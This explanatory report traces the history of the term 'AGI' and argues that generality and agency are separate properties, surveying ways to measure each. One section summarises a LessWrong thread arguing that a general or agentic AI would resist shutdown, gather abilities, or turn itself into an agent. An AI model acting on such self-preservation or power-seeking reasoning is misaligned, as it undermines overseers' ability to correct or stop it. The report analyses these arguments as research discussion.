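# Generality and agency in AI, and why the word "AGI" causes confusion

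## Where the word AGI came from, and the claim to be examined

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a name for AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual work, as people can, unlike earlier programs, which mostly handled one task each. The leading AI companies name it as their goal, and some government strategies mention it, but people disagree about what it means. Some writers call a system AGI once it can do many kinds of task. Others require that it can learn tasks it never trained on, or that it beats people at nearly everything. The term often also implies that such a system would have goals and act on them unprompted. Some people argue that having goals is a separate property from breadth of skill, and that those who confuse the two misjudge which AI systems are dangerous.

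### Generality, agency and their neighbours

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it can do at a stated level of performance. The level matters because a program that guesses the answer to every question covers every subject, but nobody would call it general. A pocket calculator, by contrast, outperforms any person at long division but can do almost nothing else.

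Agency is the degree to which a system chooses its actions because of their effects on a goal. To measure it, researchers look at goal-directedness, which is how much the pursuit of a goal explains what the system does. A falling stone and a homing pigeon both end up somewhere predictable, but only the pigeon will go around a wall in its way.

A reference librarian at a big public library finds something useful for visitors who bring a tax form, a question about Byzantine coins or a car that will not start, but waits for each request and starts nothing unprompted. A guard dog has one aim, keeping strangers off the property, and it will circle the house, lie in wait at the gate or ignore a thrown biscuit depending on which serves that aim. At work the librarian is general but shows little agency, while the dog has agency but very little generality. Librarians have plenty of aims that they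 set aside during working hours, so the example shows only that behaviour can display one property without much of the other. It doesn't show whether anything could have broad competence and no aims at all.

Autonomy is how far a system is able and allowed to act without human direction. It depends partly on whoever deploys the system. Chaining up a guard dog takes away its autonomy but doesn't change its aim. A garden sprinkler on a timer can run unattended all summer, but it has almost no agency, because it waters the lawn even when it's raining.

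*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, uses these words differently. It uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process, so an idle system can still be an agent.

### Narrow AI and the word that opposed it

When the term AGI appeared, nearly all working AI was narrow AI, systems that each do one task or a small family of tasks. Helen Toner's 2026 essay on the term gives the examples of reading zip codes, detecting credit card fraud and filtering spam. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was a narrow system that played chess better than any person, but its skill was of no use for anything else.

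The field had begun with larger hopes. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. By the late 1990s some researchers felt that their colleagues had lost sight of these hopes. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the magazine that they took up the term "AGI" to get back to the original goal.

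As far as its later promoters know, the phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*. In it, Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, warned that self-replicating molecular factories, or AI that could run a whole military economy, would push rival states into a sudden arms race. He used the phrase for the second of these technologies. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in almost any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind, such as organising a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. He added that they need not be conscious, or have any competence that their application does not require.

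In the terms above, this definition is based on generality and performance. The machine's aims come from outside it. Gubrud worried that someone could order a fully automated war machine into action "without delay or resistance", and such a machine is close to the opposite of one with plans of its own. His paper also reports the argument that machines will inevitably escape human control, but that argument is not part of the definition.

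The phrase spread instead from a book title. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters by people who were trying to build broadly capable AI. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that their working title was "Real AI". He knew this was too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

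Goertzel did not love the phrase "artificial general intelligence", but he preferred it to "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same thing. "Strong AI" implied that other programs were "weak AI", which seemed needlessly dismissive of ones like Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" another meaning, to do with whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that the word was also flawed, because no real system will ever be totally general. Systems can only be more or less general. He treated a system's generality as separate from its intelligence, much as this report separates generality from performance.

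Goertzel also hoped the new word would bring in support. He said in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser 2013), that a main goal had been to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects. In 2006 he and Bruce Klein, a futurist, organised a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, where he realised how many researchers had kept quiet about their ambition to build general AI for fear of their reputations. A yearly conference, deliberately open to every approach, began in 2008. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time but outside this group, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She has a point about the history, since work on several of the narrow goals that the term made look small, including game-playing, later helped the whole field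 advance.

### "Controls itself autonomously"

Goertzel and Pennachin published their collection *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007 (Goertzel's post misremembers the year as 2005). The first chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, defends work on general intelligence by arguing that the best way to build one aspect of a mind by itself is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. They were answering researchers on narrow AI, the usual approach at the time, who presupposed that solving small problems in isolation would contribute a good deal to solving the large one.

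Under this definition, an AGI is a program that can solve many kinds of hard problem across many fields, and that also "controls itself autonomously" and has its own mental life and character, including worries and predispositions. The first half is generality, but greater breadth would not supply the second half. A program could solve problems in every domain and still have no worries, no predispositions and no control over what it did next. Such a program might well count as AGI by Gubrud's definition, but not by this one.

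It is hard to say how much weight the second half carried. The chapter's review of earlier projects suggests quite a lot. It faults SOAR, a long-running attempt at a unified model of human thinking, for having no "real autonomy or self-understanding", and calls it a disembodied problem-solving tool. Cyc, an enormous hand-typed store of common-sense knowledge, comes off little better, because its makers had no systematic programme aimed at autonomous, creative intelligence. But a few pages later the chapter lists five abilities that an AGI should have, and self-control is missing. The list asks for:

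- problem-solving that no single domain restricts, in the sense in which a person's is unrestricted
- most probably, extra efficiency in particular domains
- joint use of the general and the specialised abilities
- learning from the environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers
- improvement at new types of problem with experience.

Autonomy appears again just after the list, but only as a description of how the system should learn. The definition never mentions a goal. The words "autonomously" and "predispositions" suggest a system with its own purposes but don't quite require one. Agency, or something close to it, seems to have been part of one early meaning of AGI, though even the people who put it there did not hold to it consistently.

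Later definitions differed on whether to include agency. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *agi (disambiguation)*, by Sun, quotes this definition in a history of the term. It makes agency part of intelligence and treats breadth as how many environments the agent can cope with. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a 2012 volume on the foundations of the field, describe AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, able to generalise to fundamentally new areas. Their description does not mention autonomy. They also treat the precise definition as part of what the field studies, with different theories defining it somewhat differently. That tolerance suited a community open to every approach, and it may be one reason why no single definition became standard.

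AI companies now have the same disagreement about whether AGI must be autonomous. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while researchers at Google DeepMind, who grade AI by level of skill, hold that a system can be AGI without autonomy. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives the original meaning as an autonomous computer able to do any task a person can, including physical tasks, which is closer to the 2007 book's meaning than to Gubrud's.

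### A forum answer and its two theses

In the spring of 2023, someone on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, asked *Why does advanced AI want not to be shut down*. The questioner reasoned that people fear death because evolution shaped them to, and that a neural network has no such history. One person based their whole reply on the G in AGI. They argued that a general system with a task beyond its abilities will work out how to get more abilities, and will also work out that it cannot finish the task once someone turns it off.

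Another participant disagreed, apparently in direct response to that reply. This person said that "AGI" means any of four things to different people: AI that can do a wide range of tasks, AI capable of meta-learning (learning how to learn, and so acquiring skills that nobody trained in), AI that is consistently superhuman, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in most or all intellectual work. They added that the word almost always creates confusion, and that agency, not generality, makes the difference. The answer links to a tweet of 28 March 2023 by a user called parafactual, so it was written no earlier than that day. The four senses probably come from that user.

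The answer makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that "AGI" has several senses and people slide between them. The second is that one kind of danger, where a system resists shutdown or gathers power to protect its task, goes with agency, and that generality alone does not produce it. Agreeing on one sense of "AGI" would not affect whether the second claim is true. Broad competence might still turn out to bring goals with it, which would undermine the second claim but not the first. The second claim covers only this kind of danger, and the answer does not deny that someone can do a great deal of harm with a system that has no goals.

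The four senses concern range, learning and level of skill, and none mentions agency. The 2007 book, however, described a self-controlling program, so a reader who learned the word there could object that AGI includes something like agency by definition. The objection is historically fair, but it does little to weaken the claim about machines. It would mean only that a broad, passive system should not be called AGI, and would leave open whether such a system could exist and whether it would resist shutdown.

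The answer's evidence comes from language models, which developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and do tasks. According to the answer, current models are general without being superhuman. When a task is beyond its abilities, such a model recognizes this and tells the user. The user can supply the missing capabilities, but the model was never desperate for them. A reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards for the results of its actions, would be desperate for them because it is highly agentic.

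"Current" there means early 2023, when most people met a language model as a chat program that wrote a reply and stopped. The contrast is less clear now, because developers often run a model inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can use the result of one step in choosing the next. They also train language models with reinforcement learning, so the same system can be both a language model and a reinforcement learner. Another participant in the thread expected the first of these changes. This participant argued that language models are not agents by themselves, but that people will build agents on top of them, because a user who wants an assistant to book flights and hotels wants something that can form a plan and carry it out.

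Another reply argued that tool AI, meaning AI that answers or computes on request and pursues no goal of its own, would not stay that way. It suggested that if someone asks a clever enough tool how to get a great many bananas, the first advice will be to turn the tool into an agent that gets bananas. This is a prediction about what general systems become, and it could be right even if generality and agency are distinct, as in the examples of the librarian and the dog.

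## Generality: what it is and how it is measured

To test whether generality and agency are separate, researchers need a measure of each that does not already include the other. Most measures of generality come from work on a different problem, how to distinguish generality from performance. A pocket calculator does arithmetic well and nothing else, whereas the first large language models could attempt a summary, a poem or a few lines of code, but did most of these rather badly. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe et al., 2021) described the language models of the time as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks.

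In *cubefox's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong user cubefox describes a common picture with two axes, intelligence and generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is fairly intelligent but narrow, while people are both intelligent and general. Elsewhere cubefox argues, using "intelligence" in a sense close to performance, that someone with a PhD is more intelligent than a child but no more general, and that people are much more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general.

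The claim about the PhD holds only if the required level is set relative to the person. A six-year-old can talk, draw, count, climb and console a friend, all at about the level of a six-year-old, without large gaps below that level. The adult is similarly even at a higher level. If the required level is competent adult work, the adult is more general because they can do more of the tasks, such as reading a lease or proving a theorem.

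The comparison with chimpanzees also depends on what one counts. The reference article *general intelligence* treats it as remarkable that people can learn far more domains than chimpanzees, and cites launching space probes as an example of what human intelligence can achieve. By contrast, cubefox emphasizes that people and other animals all predict what they are about to see and feel, and act on it in real time. Both can be right, because one species can cope with its surroundings as fluently as another and still learn fewer domains.

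### Range, evenness and transfer

People use "generality" to mean at least three quantities. Range is the number of domains in which a system can do something useful. Evenness is how consistently it succeeds at tasks of equal difficulty, whatever their subject. Transfer is how well it performs on tasks unlike any it has trained on.

A cook with recipes for two hundred dishes has range. She is also even if she makes all the simple dishes well and fails only at the elaborate ones, unlike a colleague who can make a soufflé but burns toast. Giving either of them unfamiliar vegetables and no recipe would test transfer.

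AlphaGo is narrow or fairly general depending on whether one means the trained program or the method that produced it. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes the algorithms behind AlphaGo as more general than Deep Blue, because a variant of them broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games. This doesn't contradict cubefox, because the trained program played only Go, even though the method could produce a good player of many games. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly distinguish actual generality, which concerns the skills a system already has, from potential generality, which concerns those it could learn.

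### From variance to the characteristic curve

Variance measures how far a system's results lie from their average. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) explains why it isn't enough to measure evenness. When every answer is right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. Two systems with the same average therefore always have the same variance, so the variance adds no information beyond the average.

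Variance also does not show which tasks a system fails. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compare an ordinary pocket calculator with one that can multiply only even numbers. The ordinary one is general for multiplication because it fails only when numbers are too long for its display, whereas the other fails at some easy problems.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters with two imaginary systems that each answer 24 questions, divided into six tasks and four domains. Both average 0.625. The first scores above zero on all six tasks, so the variance between its tasks is only 0.016 and it looks more general. The second scores zero on two tasks and has a variance of 0.203. But when the questions are sorted by difficulty, the second looks more general, because it is reliable on easy questions and fails on hard ones, while the first is inconsistent at every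 level. The first also gets nothing right in one of the four domains.

Their measure turns this into arithmetic:

1. Give every task a difficulty. This can come from the task itself, such as the number of items to remember, or from how many other test-takers fail at it.
2. At each difficulty, work out the system's average success, from 0 to 1. Plotted against difficulty, these averages make the agent characteristic curve.
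3. Find the area under the curve. This is the system's capability, C, in the same units as difficulty.
4. Find H, the average difficulty of the tasks at which the system succeeds, counting each level of difficulty equally. The spread, S, is the square root of (2H − C) × C, and generality is 1/S.

The fourth step works because the spread is zero in the ideal case, where a system solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. Its successes then lie evenly between zero and that difficulty, so H is exactly half of C. A system that has the same C but fails some easy tasks and solves hard ones instead has a higher H, and so a larger spread.

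The table applies the formula to five invented systems.

| What the system solves | Capability (C) | Average difficulty of its successes (H) | Spread (S) | Generality (1/S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing beyond | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Everything up to difficulty 2, nothing beyond | 2 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| All of the easiest tasks, falling steadily to none at difficulty 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
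| Half of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

On a test with equally many tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10, four of these systems would have the same average score, 50%, even though their generality ranges from 0.14 to infinity.

The two systems with no spread are equally general and unequally capable, like the adult and the child. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo use the same pair of cases and point out that the system that reaches difficulty 5 dominates the other, because it solves everything the weaker one can. Generality alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a system, since one that can do only the most trivial tasks, but never fails at them, also has infinite generality.

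High generality makes a system predictable. If a perfectly general system can solve one task, it can solve every easier one, so a user can decide whether to trust it with a task by knowing how hard the task is. If a system lacks generality, its success on a hard task is weak evidence that it can solve easier ones.

The 2018 formula instead added up the variance of a system's results at each difficulty and defined generality as one divided by the total. This also gives infinite generality to a system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. But it gives the same result for the last system in the table, which fails at every easy task and solves every hard one, because that system's results don't vary at any single difficulty. The 2021 version fixes this by giving that system the lowest possible generality for its capability.

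In both papers, "agent" means anything that takes the test. In one of the 2021 experiments, the agents are 419 programs that identify iris species from petal and sepal measurements, and nobody would say these programs have goals. The formula uses only results and difficulties, so it can measure generality without assuming agency. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, by contrast, starts with an agent that has goals.

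The measure also differs from the g factor of IQ research. Psychologists infer g from how test results vary together across a population, so it can't show how general any one person is. g is even less suited to machines, because they have no natural population. Adding a hundred copies of one odd program to the sample could make all the other programs look unusual.

### What the curves show

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters. The researchers rated the difficulty of each series using a mathematical measure of how much computation it takes to produce it. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions scored very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series based on arithmetic progressions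 but failed at simple series of other kinds.

On a separate benchmark, however, simple programs that learn from rewards had similar capability to people and were more general.

The main finding is that capability and generality are usually only weakly correlated. Among 496 people solving mazes, the correlation was 0.03. Across the 13 analyses that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues summarise, all but one of the correlations lie between −0.32 and 0.32. The exception, 0.92, came from a test in which people, macaques and neural networks had to recognise objects in distorted images. The researchers warn that this test covered a small range of difficulties and that its design may have produced the result.

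This is good evidence that evenness and performance are different. It is weaker evidence about range, because most of the tests covered a single kind of task, such as mazes or letter series. A person can perform very evenly across mazes and know nothing about anything else. The formula only covers the tasks in the test, so if the tester leaves out a whole domain, a system's weakness there will not affect its score.

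### Where the difficulties come from

The result also depends on how the tester ranks the tasks by difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed the iris programs twice. They first treated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. By this standard, the more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. When they instead ranked the flowers by how many steps a decision tree needed to classify them, the correlation was 0.11 and a different program was the most general.

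A low score may therefore reflect a badly chosen scale. In another of their analyses, ten rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had met before, and the researchers measured difficulty by the number of smells to remember. Most of the rats had low generality, because that number hardly predicted whether they would succeed. Others had assumed that the test depends on a fixed memory capacity. The researchers conclude that this assumption may be wrong, rather than that the rats were erratic.

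This matters for modern AI because people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for humans. On that scale, every failure at a seemingly obvious task lowers a system's generality. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, argues that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at such tasks, and that these errors do not by themselves show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. The paper is right that a handful of strange mistakes proves little, since the tasks may be harder for a machine than they look. But the mistakes still matter to a user deciding which jobs to hand over, because that user has a human idea of what is easy. The paper adds that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not prove broad ability either.

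In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that evaluators ask how generally and reliably a model performs instead of whether it is intelligent. They compare results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as a test of intelligence, with rankings on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers. The models that did better on the puzzles were not always the ones people preferred, and success on the puzzles did not translate into reliable results on practical tasks such as picking out names and other items from a text.

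Dhar and colleagues also imagine three engineers who each try to build a robot that can play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a single underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that none will serve all three sports. Dhar and colleagues stipulate these outcomes, so the story illustrates their position but doesn't test it. It shows that someone can want a system with broad abilities without believing in a fixed list of important tasks or in a hidden quantity called intelligence.

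Their definitions are less convincing than their argument. They first define generality as average performance across a range of tasks, so a system that excels at half the tasks can score the same as one that is mediocre at all of them. Later they object to averages for much the same reason and switch to one divided by the spread. They cite the 2021 paper for this, but use a different formula for spread, which measures how far a system's successes lie from their own average difficulty. Under this formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets a generality of about 1.2, and one that solves everything up to 5 gets about 0.3, so the weaker system is rated about four times as general. A system that solves only the tasks from 5 to 10 also gets 0.3, even though it fails at everything easy. The case for measuring generality still holds, but the 2021 formula is the better one to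 use.

### Scoring ten abilities

Characteristic curves need a scale of difficulty, which is hard to find when the tasks range from geometry to recognising a tune. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a measure of range that doesn't need such a scale. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with tasks adapted from tests that psychologists give people. The ten abilities it measures come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

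Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit won't solve | 0% | 7% |
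| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has recently learned | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
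| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Because the score for each ability is capped, exceptional skill in one area doesn't count as generality. A pocket calculator could score at most the 2% for arithmetic, and perhaps a little for speed, however many digits it could handle. GPT-5 likewise gets no more for mathematics than a well-educated adult would.

The total can still mislead, so the ten separate scores are much more useful. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, which the test checks with questions such as what the user discussed with someone yesterday. A future model that still scored zero for memory storage but got full marks on the other nine abilities would total 90%. It would seem almost finished, yet it couldn't learn a colleague's name and remember it the next day. Very different systems can also get the same total. A system with half marks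 on all ten abilities scores 50%, as does one with full marks on five and zero on the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose equal weights, to give priority to breadth, but hearing rhythms and reasoning about new problems may not matter equally to people using the system. They deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge because they want to measure the abilities of an educated mind, not its economic usefulness. A mouse would score close to zero, although cubefox counts mice as general because they can cope with the physical world. Any measure of range depends on a list of domains, and this list follows what psychologists have thought worth testing in people.

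None of the ten abilities covers the pursuit of goals. The nearest item is planning, which is part of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 1% of the total. In the sample question, the system has to arrange a fourteen-day trip through London, Bucharest and Reykjavik so that the traveller can meet a friend in Bucharest on certain days. This tests whether the system can work out how to reach a goal, but the examiner supplies the goal and the task ends with the answer. Another item checks whether a system keeps applying preferences without a reminder, but the user supplies those preferences. GPT-5 earned the full 1% for planning, which doesn't show whether it would do anything if left alone. A system could score 100%, and so be an AGI by this definition, without having any goals of its own.

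### Measuring transfer

The list barely tests transfer either. It gives 1% to adaptation, which means working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback on each guess, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Most of the other tasks test what a system can do, regardless of how much training it needed. A company could in principle raise its model's score by training it on each kind of question in turn, which would widen the model's range without making it better at learning.

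Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried to measure transfer directly. They built on AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Their score, the g-index, depends on how well a system does a task, how much training it has had and how different the task is from that training.

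In their test, a system receives an instruction in English, such as to open a browser tab, search for a video and play it. It responds with a small program built from ready-made blocks connected by wires. The researchers compare the arrangement of the blocks with that of a reference program, without running either one. They use the same kind of comparison to find the training examples closest to the task. Success earns little credit if the training included a nearly identical program, because the system may only have had to copy it, and more credit if nothing in the training looks similar.

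A good program can lose marks because its author connected the blocks in an unusual way. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting which blocks a system may use, but that also limits the tasks to those the blocks can express. The index also requires a list of everything in the training data, because without it nobody can be sure that a task is new to the system. Researchers can produce this list for a model they trained themselves, but it is much harder to produce for a commercial language model, whose training text is enormous and often secret.

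Characteristic curves could in principle measure transfer too, if the tasks tested learning instead of finished skills. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did not try this, but they point out that a single scale from easy to hard would no longer be enough, because some skills depend on others. For example, an animal can't learn to find food before it can recognise food. The difficulty of a task would also depend on how much teaching the learner gets. They describe working this out as a research programme for years to come.

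## Agency: what it is and how it is measured

The measures of generality above work on anything that can take a test, whether or not it has goals. A measure of agency should likewise not depend on how many tasks a system can do or how well it does them. This is harder, because the most obvious sign that a system has a goal is that it reaches that goal, which also takes ability.

Goal-directedness is the part of agency that researchers try to measure, and some treat the two as the same thing. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe both as acting as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction.

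Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no standard definition, even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. A fixed program that sorts someone's email overnight could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent score a system on five things: how it interacts with its surroundings, how it learns, its autonomy, its goal-directed behaviour, and its temporal coherence (consistent memory, context and intent over time). Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel profile AI agents on four dimensions, and they also treat autonomy and goals separately.

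### Autonomy, competence and consciousness

Engineers often rank machines by how much they can do without human intervention, as in the levels of driving automation for cars. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object to using such levels as shorthand for agency. A robot might operate without help on an orderly factory floor but not in a crowded public space, or it might choose its own route while people choose the destination. Constant supervision would reduce the robot's autonomy but not its agency, as with the chained guard dog.

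Wilson and colleagues treat autonomy and intention as almost interchangeable, because at the higher levels of driving automation the decisions pass from the driver to the car. This blurs the distinction again, since the passenger in a fully self-driving car still decides to go to the dentist, even though the car makes driving decisions such as which lane to take.

Agency is also different from competence at long tasks, which the evaluation group METR measures with a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. A payroll program can process ten thousand salaries without a mistake, but it never chooses anything because of its effects. A cat that spends two minutes failing to open a cupboard still shows agency, because its pawing, pulling and pushing make sense only as attempts to get in.

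Agency is a separate question from consciousness. Wilson and colleagues recount that, around the turn of the century, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave two definitions of an agent. The weak one required independence, communication, reaction to events and action towards goals, and the strong one added capacities such as belief, intention, obligation and emotion. AI researchers mostly kept the weak one. Wilson and colleagues want a definition in between, in which an action must follow rationally from a system's beliefs and desires, and an observer must be able to explain the action by them. But in their mathematics a "belief" is a probability and a "desire" is a preference for certain observations, so even this definition doesn't require the system to feel anything. The behavioural measures below can't detect feeling either, since a clockwork mouse that behaved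 exactly like a live one in every experiment would get the same scores.

Wilson and colleagues propose measuring agency by empowerment, which is how much a system's choice of action can affect what it will observe next. They compute it for a simulated creature in a T-shaped maze that contains cheese and an electric shock, and use it to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency. But empowerment seems to measure influence more than agency. Someone holding a television remote can change what is on the screen at any moment, even if they don't care what they watch.

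### The intentional stance and the thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a thing when doing so helps them predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. A neighbour can predict that a guard dog will run behind the shed by reasoning that it wants to keep the burglar out and has noticed him heading for the back gate. Nobody could make that prediction from the dog's nerve cells. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise the stance as roughly the claim that no fact independent of an observer settles whether something is a goal-directed agent. An observer can say only how well that description fits.

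We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is at 17, so it will switch on the heating. But anyone who knows that a switch closes below 20 degrees can make the same prediction, so the talk of wanting adds nothing. If predictive success is enough for something to have goals, then many simple devices have them. A stricter test would require the description in terms of goals to improve on the mechanical one. Whether something is an agent would then depend on how much the observer knows about its mechanism, and a dog might stop being an agent once neuroscience is good enough.

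In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed making the idea more precise by asking whether a goal gives a more compact description of what a system does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections. First, when a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, the description is already too short for a goal to compress it further. Second, the method looks only at what the system actually does. If a rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, nothing in its actual behaviour shows that it stops the water by accident.

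### What would happen if the world worked differently

Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they choose actions if those actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets a price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay, but the rock would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

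Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Ice on the floor means that the mouse ends up where it was heading only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right it therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it heads left, 30%. An experimenter can now change the rules:

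1. Put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese will start heading left.
2. Put the cheese back, but change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Again it will start heading left.
3. Hand out the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. It will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
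4. Make the mouse's choice of direction affect nothing at all. It will stop responding to where the cheese is. If it still responded, its movement would be following the cheese for some reason other than getting it.

The mouse must be able to detect each change, for instance through repeated trials, because otherwise the change tests nothing. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify who is making decisions and what they value if several assumptions hold. One is that every agent always makes the best choice available to it, and real mice don't. When the assumptions fail, the method can identify agents where there are none or miss real ones.

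In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use similar causal ideas to define intention, and infer the intentions of language models and reinforcement learners from how they behave.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a language model

If an engineer rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent because it would not adapt to the change. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat to work the other way round.

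The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. After training, developers usually freeze a program's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into actions. The frozen policy would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects, so in general it is not an agent by this definition, even though the program may look extremely purposeful. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues think this shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

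They do not discuss chess engines, but the test applies to those too. Suppose an engine chooses moves by searching through the positions that could follow, and someone edits its rules so that knights move like bishops. It will play differently at once, because it works out the consequences of each move during the game. A program that had stored a good move for every position would keep choosing moves suited to the old rules, even though the two programs could have played identical games before the edit. However, the searching engine is an agent only on the board. If winning a game caused its owner to switch it off, it would still try to win, because its search covers only chess positions.

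A language model that answers one question is a less clear case. Suppose a user says that the left lever opens a gate and asks which lever to pull, and the model answers "left". It would have answered "right" if the user had said that the right lever opens the gate, which looks like adapting to the effects of its action. But if the user added that nobody would act on the answer, the model would most likely still name the correct lever, because that answers the question. It would then fail the fourth experiment, like a mouse that follows the cheese when its movements change nothing. Its answer depends on which lever opens the gate, but it doesn't choose the answer to get the gate open.

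But a single answer can show agency. If a model learns that the reader will do the opposite of whatever it advises, and reverses its advice so that the gate still opens, it has chosen its words for their effect.

The same model can also be put in a scaffold that lets it pull the levers and see the result. If someone secretly swaps the wiring, the model pulls the left lever, sees that the gate is still shut, pulls the right one, and tries the right one first at the next gate. It adapts without being retrained because the record of earlier attempts is part of its input. If it also stops favoring either lever once it learns that neither is connected to the gate, then the model, scaffold and record together are an agent with respect to the gate. They are not an agent if the model just pulls the left lever fifty times in a row, even though it has tools and runs in a loop.

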